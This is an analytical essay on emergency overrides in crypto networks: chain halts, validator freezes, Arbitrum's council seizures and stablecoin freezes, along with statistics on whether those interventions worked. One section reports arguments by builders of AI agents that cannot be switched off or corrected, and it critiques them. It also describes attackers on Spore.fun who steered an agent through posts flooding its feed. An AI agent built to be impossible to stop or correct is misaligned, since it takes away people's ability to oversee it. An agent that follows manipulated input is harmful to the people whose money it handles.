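On February 21, 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support rolling the chain back. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's core developers for the Foundation, explained why a repeat of 2016 was not practical.

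The thieves had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff saw one transaction on their screens and signed another. The signatures were valid under the blockchain's rules, and no program on the blockchain had malfunctioned, whereas the DAO's contract had an identifiable fault.

There was also no time to organize a response, because Bybit's thieves, unlike The DAO's attacker, could move the money immediately and began splitting it among many addresses. A fork like the one in 2016, which changed a few account balances, would have worked only while the money stayed in known places.

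By 2025 Ethereum also had far more connections to other systems. If a thief traded stolen ether for bitcoin, erasing the trade from Ethereum would take the ether back from the buyer but would not return the buyer's bitcoin. The same problem would affect loans, transfers to other blockchains and sales for ordinary money, including those made by people who had never dealt with the thief.

Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to replace its losses, and kept paying customers' withdrawals. The refusal was easier to accept because the loss fell on a company that could survive it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Ethereum's users would do if a rescue were feasible and the victims had no one else to turn to. But it does show that overrides harm bystanders more as more people build on a system.

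### Balancer's expired power to pause

Balancer is an application that lets people deposit tokens in shared pools, which others then trade against. Its developers included a power to pause new pools, and set that power to expire after a fixed time. The power protected users while the code was new, and its expiry assured them that eventually nobody could interfere with their money.

On November 3, 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in some of the pools to steal more than $100 million. Many of those pools had been running for years, and the power to pause them had lapsed. According to Elem and Talmon, a newer version of the pools was paused automatically during the same attack. The expiry date therefore had a measurable cost for depositors who had trusted the older code because it had lasted so long.

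Other people then stepped in anyway. The people running Berachain, a blockchain with an exchange built on Balancer's code, halted the whole chain. The freezes on Sonic and Gnosis Chain that month were responses to the same flaw. Balancer's developers could give up their own power, but they couldn't limit the power of the people running the underlying blockchains. Some of the measures those people took were much broader than pausing a pool. Halting Berachain interrupted all its users, including those who had never deposited anything in a pool.

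### The case for agents without an off switch

Some builders of AI agents make the same argument. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied recordings of ten public talks and interviewed 13 people who had deployed agents on decentralized infrastructure. They found that the main motive for using this infrastructure was distrust of the people and companies that would otherwise be in control.

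Investors in an agent's token worry that its maker will sell a large holding and disappear. If only the agent has the private keys, the maker can't do this. Another interviewee said that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody can hijack it. A third valued an agent's ability to keep carrying out a policy after the people who wrote it have left. By this reasoning, an off switch is a weakness because whoever holds it has power over everyone else's money. Hu and colleagues accept that it "defeats the purpose of trustlessness".

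Most of the interviewees were developers or founders in the industry, so the study is better evidence of why people build these agents than of whether anyone should. Hu and Rong write that builders currently treat any capacity to intervene as a vulnerability, and that this is a design choice, not a technical necessity. They suggest research into systems that resist arbitrary interference but allow intervention under carefully specified conditions. Qu and colleagues say they do not advocate building a fully self-sovereign agent.

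The argument is weaker for AI agents than for smart contracts. A smart contract's code determines what it will do, so a careful reader can check it before depositing money. An agent built on a language model can run exactly the program its makers published and still do something nobody expected. On Spore.fun, the 2024 experiment with self-funding agents, attackers flooded an agent's social media feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent acted as though it owned the token. They did not have to change its code. Sealing such an agent against interference also prevents anyone from correcting it. Hu and colleagues regard this as the central dilemma, because users who no longer have to trust an operator must instead trust a model that makes mistakes.

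A stop that triggers automatically might satisfy both sides. One interviewee described a kill switch on Spore.fun that stopped running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. Nobody could abuse the power because no person made the decision. But the rule measured popularity, not harm, so an agent that was making money by defrauding people would have kept running. A better trigger would need to detect harm reliably, which is much harder to code than a price check.

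Few agents are as independent as their builders would like. Another interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* says most current agents fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services.

### Who pays when nobody acts

If people can change the rules, leaving the rules alone is also a decision, and it harms some people. Some supporters of EIP-999 argued that a network has a moral duty to act when a bug is provable and fixing it would do less harm than the bug did. In his essay on neutrality, Buterin also warns against "neutrality maximalism", the belief that people should do nothing that they can't do with complete neutrality, because it would leave problems without a perfectly neutral solution unsolved. He was writing about how to pay for software development, but the same reasoning applies to rescues.

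Defenders of fixed rules can reply that refusing a rescue harms people who are easy to identify and protects people nobody can name, the users who would otherwise have lost money to a bribed committee or a stolen key. Fixed rules also allow other kinds of help. Bybit's lenders covered its customers' losses without changing Ethereum's record, and users who know that no rescue is coming can deposit less or buy insurance.

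Developers can also put protections into the rules before anything goes wrong. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, which lets an application's developers list states that should never occur. The operator that puts transactions in order simulates each one first and drops any that would produce such a state. The blockchain Linea adopted the system in January 2026. The system protects only against dangers that someone thought to list. Elem and Talmon still count it as a power held by key holders, because the operator decides whether to enforce the list.

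This reply is reasonable when the people who lose money chose to take the risk. It is weaker for the owners of Parity wallets, who chose the wallet but could not have repaired the library. It fails for people who never agreed to the rules, such as strangers whom an agent defrauds or whose computers it attacks. The investors' wish for certainty gives those people no reason to accept the harm.

Hu and Fangting reach a similar conclusion about agents that outlive their owners, for which immutability becomes "the guarantee that nobody can stop what nobody owns". They compare such agents to invasive species that nobody can eradicate, and expect people to contain them from outside. Websites could stop listing the agent, the companies that issue digital dollars could freeze its funds, and data providers could refuse to serve it. Each measure depends on an operator who is able and willing to act.

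## The operators who can act: miners, validators and core developers

In the first hour of a crisis, usually only the people who run or maintain the system can stop the damage. A thief can move stolen money in minutes, while users may argue for weeks about what should happen to it. Validators can refuse a transaction immediately. Core developers, the small group of programmers who maintain a blockchain's main software, often know before anyone else what has gone wrong and which repairs would make it worse.

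Supporters of this view also argue that people who could prevent harm and choose not to bear some moral responsibility for it. In *From Passive Upgrades to Active Governance on Stellar*, Nicolas Barry writes that letting an obviously bad outcome stand "is still a choice". Barry also argues that validators already exercise judgment on behalf of other people whenever they agree to change the network's settings, and that they would do better to exercise it openly.

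Operators may even need encouragement to act. Elem and Talmon note that acting puts an operator on record, while doing nothing makes it easier to deny responsibility. Inaction can therefore be safer for an operator's career even when it harms the system.

### Bitcoin's accidental split of March 2013

Bitcoin's developers and miners first carried out an emergency repair in August 2010, after an arithmetic error let one transaction create over 184 billion bitcoins on a network meant to have at most 21 million. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013), developers published corrected software, and a valid chain overtook the faulty one 53 blocks after the two diverged. Even non-experts could see that those coins should not exist, but the problem was less obvious in the next crisis.

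On March 11, 2013, a Bitcoin block drew on an unusually large number of earlier payments. The newest software, version 0.8, accepted it, but many computers running older versions rejected it because their database could not lock enough records at once. Miners on each side kept adding blocks to their own version of the chain. Gavin Andresen, then Bitcoin's lead developer, explained in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (2013) that the database limit had in effect unintentionally become one of Bitcoin's rules. The principle that rules should run as written cannot settle a conflict between two official versions of the rules.

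In Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructed what happened next from a public log of the chat channel the developers normally used for technical work. The developer Pieter Wuille at first emailed the others recommending that everyone upgrade to version 0.8. That seemed sensible, since Bitcoin's software follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, and about 60% of mining power was on the new version. Andresen protested in the chat that the "first rule of bitcoin" was that the majority of mining power wins.

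Another developer, Luke Dashjr, saw that it was better for miners to go back to the old software. Computers running version 0.8 could accept either chain and would switch to the older version's chain as soon as it became longer, but computers running the older versions could never accept the 0.8 chain. If most miners went back, everyone would therefore end up on one chain within hours. If they moved to 0.8 instead, the split would last until every remaining user upgraded, and in the meantime a merchant with old software could accept coins that the customer had already spent on the other chain.

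The developers still needed miners to carry this out. Michael Marsee, who ran BTC Guild, a mining pool with between 20% and 30% of Bitcoin's mining power, was in the chat. He offered to tip the balance "single handedly" and asked only for confirmation. Wuille agreed but wanted the developers to reach a consensus first, which they did about a minute later, roughly 40 minutes after recognizing the split. Marsee and Marek Palatinus, who ran a pool called Slush, then moved their pools back to the old software and gave up the rewards they had earned on the new chain. A few developers also held a key for sending a warning to every copy of Bitcoin's software, and they used it to tell miners to stop using version 0.8.

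The split lasted about six hours. Miners lost the rewards from 24 blocks, then worth about $26,000, and the payment company OKPay lost $10,000 to a user who was testing whether the same coins could be spent on both chains.

Narayanan concludes that centralized decision-making "saved the day". The old software was warning users that they might need to upgrade, so a delay of even a few hours could have put so many of them on version 0.8 that no pool could reverse the trend. A Bitcoin Magazine article, which Narayanan attributes to Vitalik Buterin, argued that if developers had done nothing, Bitcoin would have survived and people with old software would merely have had to upgrade. Both arguments are speculative, but Narayanan's is stronger because many miners left their machines unattended and could have kept the second chain alive for days, leaving merchants exposed the whole time.

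Nobody asked the merchants, the ordinary users or the pools' members, who owned the mining machines. Their interests had some influence, however. A commenter on Narayanan's post points to a line in the log where Dashjr, a minute after identifying the split, asked which side Mt. Gox, the largest exchange, was on. Members could also leave a pool, as many left Deepbit in 2011 when it passed half of all mining power. Bitcoin Magazine compared this to a democracy in which voters can reassign their vote at any time. The comparison holds when a pool misbehaves for days, but this decision took less than an hour, which left members too little time to switch pools.

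Afterward, the developers released a version of the new software that temporarily rejected oversized blocks, and they repeatedly warned users to upgrade. In August 2013 the network accepted a block that unpatched older versions could not process. People with old software then had to make the same change that the developers had spared them in March, but they had had five months to prepare.

### The BNB Chain halt of October 2022

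Around 6 p.m. Eastern time on October 6, 2022, an attacker forged a proof that caused BNB Chain's bridge to release 2 million BNB, the chain's own coin, according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*. Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of Binance, the exchange that launched the chain, soon announced, "We have asked all validators to temporarily suspend BSC" (Fortune, 2022). BSC is the abbreviation of the chain's older name.

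"Decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped," BNB Chain (2022) wrote the next day, but its team had stopped this one by contacting validators "one by one". The chain had 26 active validators out of 44, in different time zones, which slowed the process. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a 'Decentralized' Blockchain Like Binance* reports that 19 of the 26 acted together to halt the chain. About $100 million of some $560 million was lost, and the network was running again within hours.

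BNB Chain's users had about $5.45 billion in the applications that the halt suspended, but nobody consulted them or had set up a way to do so. In the same statement, the team promised votes on whether to freeze the stolen funds and whether to cover the loss with coins that the chain would otherwise have destroyed. It said it would switch on the function that lets validators vote on such questions "in the next few days". Until then, even the validators had no formal way to make joint decisions about an emergency. The people who ran the project had messaged them individually, and most of the validators complied.

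The halt probably saved several hundred million dollars, so critics mostly objected to how easy it had been. The blockchain engineer Zak Cole told Blockworks that stopping a chain should take "a huge amount of coordination" among operators who ideally don't know one another. In Forkast's report, Narek Gevorgyan of the portfolio company CoinStats said the response was good incident management but revealed a "single point of failure". Both criticisms apply even though the halt worked, because someone else might send the same message for a different reason.

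### Sui's freeze and the vote on recovery

Sui's validators stopped a thief while keeping their chain running. On May 22, 2025, an attacker began stealing from Cetus, Sui's largest exchange application, through a flaw in a code library that Cetus had chosen. Sui's own software worked correctly. Cetus shut its main trading pools 27 minutes after the attack started, but the attacker already had the money.

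The validators could intervene because each keeps an ordinary configuration file listing addresses whose transactions its computer will ignore. If validators with over a third of the stake, or deposited coins, list the same address, its transactions can no longer get enough votes to go through. ITC.ua's timeline shows validators starting to block the attacker at 12:50 UTC, about two hours and 20 minutes after the attack began. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* gives an hour and 20 minutes, which looks like a subtraction error. The attacker moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum before enough validators had joined in to freeze the rest.

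Accounts differ on how independently the validators acted. A representative of the Sui Foundation, which supports the chain's development, told Blockworks (*$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*) that neither the Foundation nor Mysten Labs, which writes much of Sui's software, could block addresses or control validators. Chainflow (2025), which runs one of the validators, described responding promptly to an "initial call" to block the addresses. It also wrote that many validators depend on large amounts of stake from the Foundation, which can create conflicts of interest.

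Both accounts can be accurate. The Foundation could not edit a validator's file. But a validator needed 30 million SUI in stake, then worth about $114 million, and one that relied on the Foundation for much of that stake had good reason to take a request from it seriously. Neither Blockworks nor Chainflow reports that the Foundation threatened anyone.

Freezing the money did not return it. Mysten Labs published a code change that would have let a chosen recovery transaction go through without the owner's signature, but withdrew it within hours after a backlash. Cetus then asked for a vote on a narrower version. It would let a designated address act as the attacker's two addresses for exactly two transactions, which would move the frozen coins into a shared wallet.

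The Sui Foundation's rules allowed seven days of voting from May 27, or as few as two if the remaining votes could no longer change a "yes" result. More than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and "yes" had to beat "no". The vote ended early on May 29 with 90.9% of stake in favor and less than 1% against, as Jakobson reported in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. The same basic power had caused a backlash as a code change, but validators easily approved it as a public proposal with narrow limits.

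The 90.9% reflects validators' decisions, weighted by coins that mostly belonged to other people. A token holder who disagreed with their validator could only move their coins to another one. Chainflow voted yes but called the vote rushed, because within 48 hours a validator had to decide and tell its delegators, who then had to consider moving their coins. In *Rethinking Decentralization through Sui* (2025), Steve, an analyst at the research firm Four Pillars, points to the blockchain Cosmos, where holders can override their validator's vote on a particular proposal. Sui's holders had no such option, so the result shows near-unanimity among the operators but is little evidence of what the holders wanted.

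The Foundation abstained, so its coins were not counted, but it had helped coordinate the freeze, had run the vote and had agreed to lend Cetus money to repay customers. It also held two of the six keys to the shared wallet, while Cetus and the security firm OtterSec held two each. Releasing the money required four signatures, and the Foundation said it would sign only if other signers were unable to. Cetus therefore could not spend the money alone, but a neutral party would not normally lend to one side and hold keys to the disputed funds.

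### Flow's narrower repair

Flow's validators halted the network in December 2025 and used the time to prepare a smaller intervention, which Flow called "Isolated Recovery". The intervention restricted 1,060 addresses. Elem and Talmon describe a second step, in which the Community Governance Council destroyed the counterfeit tokens within limits the validators had authorized.

The halt still interrupted everyone on Flow. But the attacker had taken only about $3.9 million, and a rollback could easily have cost honest users more.

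Elem and Talmon found no sign that narrow measures were less likely to work in the 52 cases they checked closely. Interventions aimed at particular accounts or functions contained 43.5% of the losses on average, compared with 40.4% for those that affected an entire application or network. The comparison is rough, because operators can only freeze particular accounts when they know which ones to freeze, and those may be the easier cases. Even so, operators who choose a broader measure should have to explain why a narrower one wouldn't do.

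### Whether the ability to act gives a right to act

A passer-by who sees smoke may break a neighbor's window to put out a fire, because the house could burn down while they looked for the owner. This permission covers only what is necessary to stop the danger and ends once the danger has passed, so the passer-by may not then decide who gets to live there.

Operators can claim a similar right. It covers the BNB Chain halt and Sui's initial freeze, since in both cases a thief was moving money and delay would have made recovery impossible. It doesn't cover moving the frozen coins to someone else, because by then the emergency was over. Chainflow drew a similar distinction, comparing the freeze to stopping a patient's bleeding and the recovery to treatment, which allows more time for thought.

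Bitcoin's case is harder to classify. Reverting to the old chain permanently deprived some miners of their rewards, but leaving the split alone would also have made one set of blocks worthless. Someone would have lost money whatever the decision, and the losses from reverting were relatively small.

A temporary measure can also limit later choices. When Sui's validators voted on May 27, $162 million had already been frozen for five days. A "no" vote would have left the freeze in place, keeping the money from both the thief and the victims, so even someone who thought the freeze was wrong had reason to vote yes. Nobody held a vote on the freeze itself. Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital, whom Jakobson quotes, called this "Freeze first, govern later" and worried that it would make future interventions easier to justify. Sheikhalian still defended the result, arguing that informal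 agreement among validators is meant for cases like this.

Operators' expertise supports their authority on some questions much more than on others. Narayanan contrasts the 2013 split with Bitcoin's later dispute over how large blocks should be. In 2013 everyone wanted a single working chain, and the developers knew how to get one. The block size dispute had no correct answer because the parties had different goals, so the developers' technical reputation could not settle it.

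The Cetus theft raised both kinds of question. Validators were well placed to know which addresses to block, but their expertise was little help in deciding whether a network should rescue the customers of one application that had used faulty code. Steve asks whether a country should compensate the victims if hackers break into its largest telephone company, and whether Sui would step in over a $20 theft. Without a published standard, the victims of the next theft can't know whether to expect help, and the operators can choose whom to favor.

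### When a few firms dominate the operators

Requiring the holders of more than a third of stake to agree to a freeze protects users only if those holders decide independently. Chainflow counted 19 entities that together controlled more than a third of Sui's stake. In Bitcoinist's *SUI’s $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash*, the investor Justin Bons cited Sui's small number of validators (114) and its founders' large share of the stake as evidence that the chain was centralized. If many of the 19 depend on one foundation for their income, a vote that meets the threshold may reflect that foundation's influence as much as agreement among them.

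Concentration also makes rescues possible. Narayanan doubts that Bitcoin could have reversed its split if thousands of small miners had controlled the network, because each would have waited to see what the others did. BNB Chain could stop within hours because its team had only 26 active validators to contact. A network whose operators are too numerous and independent to pressure may also be unable to act in the first hour. The concentration that lets operators act quickly also makes their consent less meaningful.

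After the 2013 split, Bitcoin Magazine reported that a small number of pools and large miners controlled over 70% of mining power. Some people, it said, wondered whether these operators could also reverse big thefts, block payments from the drug market Silk Road or even raise the limit of 21 million bitcoins. The magazine called this unlikely because members would leave any pool that broke the rules.

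That protection is limited on a chain like Sui, where a dominant foundation can supply much of the stake, so token holders who leave a validator may not have enough coins to change the outcome. A buyer with enough tokens may also be able to replace the operators, as happened to Steem's witnesses in 2020.

Sheikhalian said it would have been "a different story" if Sui's validators had acted at a government's request. Most users would have struggled to tell the difference, since the validators would have edited the same file. Once a few firms have shown that they can freeze an account when a foundation asks, officials know whom to approach. The firms can still refuse, but not on the grounds that a freeze is impossible.

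### VeChain's blocklist and permission given in advance

Operators might avoid these problems by getting permission first. VeChain said it had done so, citing a 2019 community vote when it defended its blocklist from Bybit's criticism. Elem and Talmon side with VeChain, arguing that two mechanisms can freeze accounts in exactly the same way and still differ greatly in how much users have to trust whoever is in charge.

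The vote is a good answer to the charge that the power was secret or held by one person, but a weaker justification for adding addresses years later. The community voted after a theft, when people would naturally have had one group of thieves in mind, and those who bought VeChain's coins afterward had no say. If operators can add addresses without consulting the community again, the old vote has given them something close to an administrator's power. The power belongs to the community in a fuller sense only if its members can see the list, object to an entry and abolish the list.

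Stellar has gone further in writing such a power into its rules. Its validators had already blocked transactions in two emergencies, a software bug in October 2025 and a theft from an application in February 2026. A new feature, Quorum Freeze, now lets them do so by voting on the blockchain itself. According to the Stellar Development Foundation's *Quorum Freeze (CAP-77)*, the vote takes minutes, whereas an emergency software update takes hours. Frozen accounts appear in the public record. Validators can lift a freeze, or keep it in place and approve a single transaction, such as the return of stolen money.

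The Foundation argues that on networks with anonymous validators, nobody can say "by whose authority" a freeze takes place. Stellar's validators are known organizations that publicly declare which others they trust. Publishing their names makes it possible to hold them accountable, which is an improvement over private messages and configuration files. But users who know who froze their account may still have had no say in giving them that power.

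A central organization still influences Stellar. Barry acknowledges that validators often "rely heavily" on the Foundation to explain changes and frame their decisions, and wants validators to get involved earlier and on more subjects. The validators also still have to agree on when a freeze is justified.

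## A small council with limited emergency powers

A project can let a security council handle emergencies. The council is a small group authorized in advance to act on a protocol, usually when a set number of members sign. Supporters accept that only a few people can act in the first hour of a crisis, but they want users to know beforehand who those people are, what they may do, and how to hold them to account.

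The idea is much older than blockchains. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for particular emergencies, and Elem and Talmon cite these dictators as the classic example of extraordinary power meant to restore the ordinary order. They also cite Poland's emergency rules, which allow special measures only as a last resort, rule out implied powers and require measures to be proportionate to the threat.

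Some blockchain councils have similarly tight limits. Curve, an exchange application, has an Emergency DAO that can stop the payment of reward tokens but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals, so users could still take their money out even if its members abused their power. The council on Arbitrum, a much larger system, has far more power.

### How Arbitrum's council moved a thief's ether

Arbitrum One is a "layer-2" network. It processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum does, but contracts on Ethereum hold its users' deposits and settle its results. Holders of ARB, Arbitrum's token, elect a Security Council of 12 members. If nine of them sign, they can replace the network's core contracts immediately.

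In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that gives people a tradable token, rsETH, in return for deposits of ether. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* reports that the Arbitrum Security Council froze 30,766 ether linked to the theft at an address on Arbitrum, and that law enforcement had advised the council on the thief's identity. Coinpedia's *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* adds that nine members voted to act, the minimum required.

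Council members acted at 11:26 p.m. US Eastern time on April 20, according to DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The council's forum post dates the action to April 21, the day Arbitrum announced it.

Arbitrum had no function for freezing ether, so the council created a temporary way to move it. People can send transactions to Arbitrum through the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes along the sender's address. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes three steps:

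1. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that had one extra function, which could send a transaction in the name of any address.
2. It used that function to send a transfer in the thief's name, which moved the ether to a holding address.
3. It restored the original Inbox.

The three steps ran as a single operation, so nobody else could use the extra function. Arbitrum's contributors had written the code, and the council checked it before signing. The thief still had a valid private key, but the address it controlled no longer held the ether.

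Arbitrum's council froze the money, but only a vote of the DAO, in which ARB holders vote directly or through delegates, could decide who should get it and release it. On Sui, by contrast, the validators who froze the Cetus thief's coins also voted on what to do with them.

### The objection that nobody had published any criteria

Most people who replied to the council's post thanked it, but several asked which rules it had followed. One wrote that "there's no published criteria for when this power can be triggered" and that the council hadn't disclosed whether outside authorities took part in the decision. This person asked for a policy defining what justifies bypassing a vote, who can request it and what the council must report afterward.

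Another commenter, Robby Greenfield, called the seizure the right decision but pointed out that the power behind it could be used for more than recovering stolen money. Signers who can send a transaction in a thief's name can also send one in any other user's name. Removing the extra function afterward offers little protection, because the same nine people could put it back.

Greenfield also described the danger of having no such council. During the same crisis, the DAO that runs Aave, a lending application, could not change its risk settings fast enough while about $8 billion was exposed.

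One defender of the council argued that it had acted within a narrow scope and left the release to the DAO, which was "the right shape". This fairly describes how the council behaved, but its authority was much broader. Arbitrum's constitution, the DAO's founding rules, gives the council emergency powers, so ARB holders had agreed to emergency action in general. It is much less clear that they had agreed to let the council move coins out of someone's account, especially since few of them would have known this was technically possible.

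Griff Green, who had helped rescue The DAO's money in 2016, was one of the people who made the decision. index.vn (2026) reproduces his public explanation, that "all it takes for evil to triumph is for good men to do nothing". The unelected volunteers of 2016 could have made the same argument, because anyone able to help can appeal to the duty to prevent harm. A council with published criteria could also have pointed to a rule that covered the case.

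Thieves can plan around published criteria, and no list will cover every emergency. Elem and Talmon suggest a compromise based on a discussion at Gnosis, whose co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors that its team might consider before intervening. These factors included the type of exploit, how new it was, whether anyone had audited the code and how much of the chain's money was affected. Elem and Talmon propose setting a threshold for each factor, combining them into a score and publishing the system before the next incident. A council could still use its judgment, but users could compare its decision with the criteria it had committed to in advance.

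### Seven weeks to give the money back

The council had moved the ether within days of the theft. Releasing it was much slower. Goverland, a site for following DAO votes, shows a timetable of about 49 days:

- a week of discussion on the forum
- a week for a first, non-binding vote
- three days' notice, then 14 to 16 days of binding voting
- about 18 days of waiting periods before the result takes effect

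In the *[Constitutional] AIP* forum thread, one participant acknowledged that the delay was costing some victims more each day while their money was stuck, and suggested skipping the first vote and using part of the time saved for more discussion.

The DAO held the first vote anyway. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Backs $71M Kelp ETH Release* reports 90.96% support and less than 1% opposition, with most of the rest abstaining. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* describes the vote as only the second of many steps. On May 11, after a court order, Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) changed the recipient to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC.

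The slow process did let outsiders check the details. Before the binding vote ended, a forum member compared the *[Constitutional] AIP* proposal with the transaction it would trigger and found that the transaction would send about 0.05 ether too little. The sum was trivial, but nobody outside the council and its helpers had a similar chance to check the seizure in April.

The council also uses its power for routine repairs. In a later post with the same title as its April one, the Arbitrum Security Council reported fixing a flaw in a contract in Arbitrum's voting system. The Arbitrum Foundation raised the problem on May 22, and the council finished the repair about 66 hours later. No money was at risk, but the council still had good reason to bypass the DAO, because seven weeks of public discussion would have revealed the flaw to attackers long before anyone fixed it.

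### The Binance theft and the second seizure

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. The exchange's *Security Incident Update* gives early findings that point to an engineer's compromised laptop, which let the attacker submit unauthorized withdrawals without stealing any private keys. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC.

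Arbitrum's council used the same method again about four hours later. It moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million, to a holding address. Nine of the 12 members had again approved, according to *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026). The seizure covered less than half a percent of the stolen money.

On November 5 Binance asked the DAO to release the frozen funds. *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, describes a plan to change the Inbox contract again, transfer the funds to Binance and restore the contract. Binance also offered to cover, without limit, any legal costs of the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software.

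That offer is reasonable, since people who sign a transfer of disputed money could face lawsuits. But it gives large companies an advantage. An ordinary user who lost $20,000 could not make the same promise, and a council member might reasonably hesitate to sign without that promise.

The proposal needed at least 150 million ARB to meet its quorum. By December 2 it had 160.6 million votes in favor, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on December 4. Any transfer would then be delayed by at least 18 days and also depended on court restrictions. The votes in favor were about 1.6% of the roughly 10 billion ARB in existence, a smaller share than supported the Ethereum fork in 2016. Without the seizure, the thieves would have controlled almost half as much ARB as the quorum required.

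### What token issuers and other networks did

The companies that issue digital dollars froze far more than the council did. Novaknown, citing the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) gives higher totals of over $1.5 billion for Tether and $1.1 billion for Circle. The lower figures probably cover only the first round of freezes.

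*Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (Basis Desk, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Elliptic that these freezes and Arbitrum's seizure together covered about 44% of the stolen money, and contrasts this with a recovery rate of about 3% after the Bybit theft. The comparison somewhat overstates the success of the freezes and seizure because frozen money has not yet been returned to anyone.

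Circle had previously refused to freeze coins without a court order. Weeks and Kharif note that getting one could take so long that the ruling no longer mattered. This time, Circle and Tether both acted after requests from Binance and the US government. Tether had often acted faster than Circle, but critics complained that it froze some suspicious coins and let others go.

The companies are easy to identify, which is one thing supporters of councils demand. But coin holders did not elect them and cannot vote on releasing the money. That matters because freezes can affect the wrong people. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the thieves.

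A council can seize only the assets still on its network when nine people have signed, so the thieves had good reason to move assets out of reach. Bitcoin and Ethereum have no issuer or council that could freeze their coins. Novaknown put the thieves' remaining bitcoin and ether at about $2.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into bitcoin by November 7.

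The users of a layer-2 network have less protection from a council than Ethereum's users had from the 2016 fork. Basis Desk cites the tracking site L2BEAT, which found that 79 of 83 such networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect. Staying on the old version isn't practical either, because contracts on Ethereum hold the deposits, and a separate copy of Arbitrum would have no ether behind its coins.

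### Speed and success in 52 interventions

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026. They judged that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them, with total losses of $9.6 billion, and found that someone had used such a power in 130. Their results for the 52 interventions they checked closely were:

| Who intervened | Cases | Median time to contain the problem | Average success |
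|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated bodies, including councils | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Collective votes | 5 | Days or more | 87.8% |

The success rate appears to be the average share of money saved. The Sui case, for instance, has a success rate of 73%, roughly the share of the stolen money that validators froze.

The votes' success rate is weak evidence of how well a vote would stop a theft, even though slower groups appear to do better in the table. Elem and Talmon describe the five votes as a small, mixed set, and most of them came after the danger had passed. Freezes had already trapped the money on Sui and Gnosis Chain, and The DAO's waiting periods had done the same in 2016, so voters were only deciding what to do with it.

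The average also depends heavily on which cases are counted. The percentages on the project's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Legitimate Overrides*, imply six votes instead of five, with an average success of 77%. Elem and Talmon later reclassified some cases. If the website has the older count, dropping one case with low success raised the average by almost 11 points.

Key holders are harder to assess because they handle most emergencies, including attacks that are over before anyone can respond. In a flash loan attack, for example, a thief borrows money, uses it to exploit a flaw and repays it, all within one transaction. A team that pauses the application ten minutes later has acted quickly but may have nothing left to save. Elem and Talmon also measure response time from when someone notices the problem rather than when the theft begins, and the 2022 theft from the Ronin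 bridge went unnoticed for six days.

Councils may get more favorable cases. Elem and Talmon list the 2021 Poly Network theft as an example of action by a delegated body, although the attacker chose to return the $611 million. If they included it among the nine cases, it would raise the average for councils without showing that councils are effective. With so few cases, one or two like this could account for much of the gap between 38.0% and 54.4%.

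A fairer test would compare fast and slow responses to similar attacks. According to the website, responses within 60 minutes prevented 82.5% of losses, and those after 24 hours only 10.9%. But the project's forum post, *Legitimate Overrides*, gives the same two percentages as the success rates for 2025 and 2024. It is very unlikely that both descriptions are correct, so neither figure is safe to use. It still makes sense that speed helps during a theft, but this data can't show by how much.

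### Whether the losses follow a power law

In the data, fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that an emergency power might have reduced. The Binance theft alone equaled about two-thirds of all such losses over the previous decade.

Elem and Talmon go further and conclude that the losses follow a power law, a curve on which very large losses are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. They fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 and checked it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of losses below each size in the data and on the curve, and finds the largest gap. They report a gap of D = 0.150, or 15 percentage points, and p < 0.001.

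This is evidence against the power law, though they treat it as confirmation. Here, p is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the losses really did follow the curve, so a value below 0.001 means this would happen less than once in a thousand tries. In many other tests, a small p supports the researchers' theory because the theory being tested is that nothing interesting is going on, but this test is of the power law itself.

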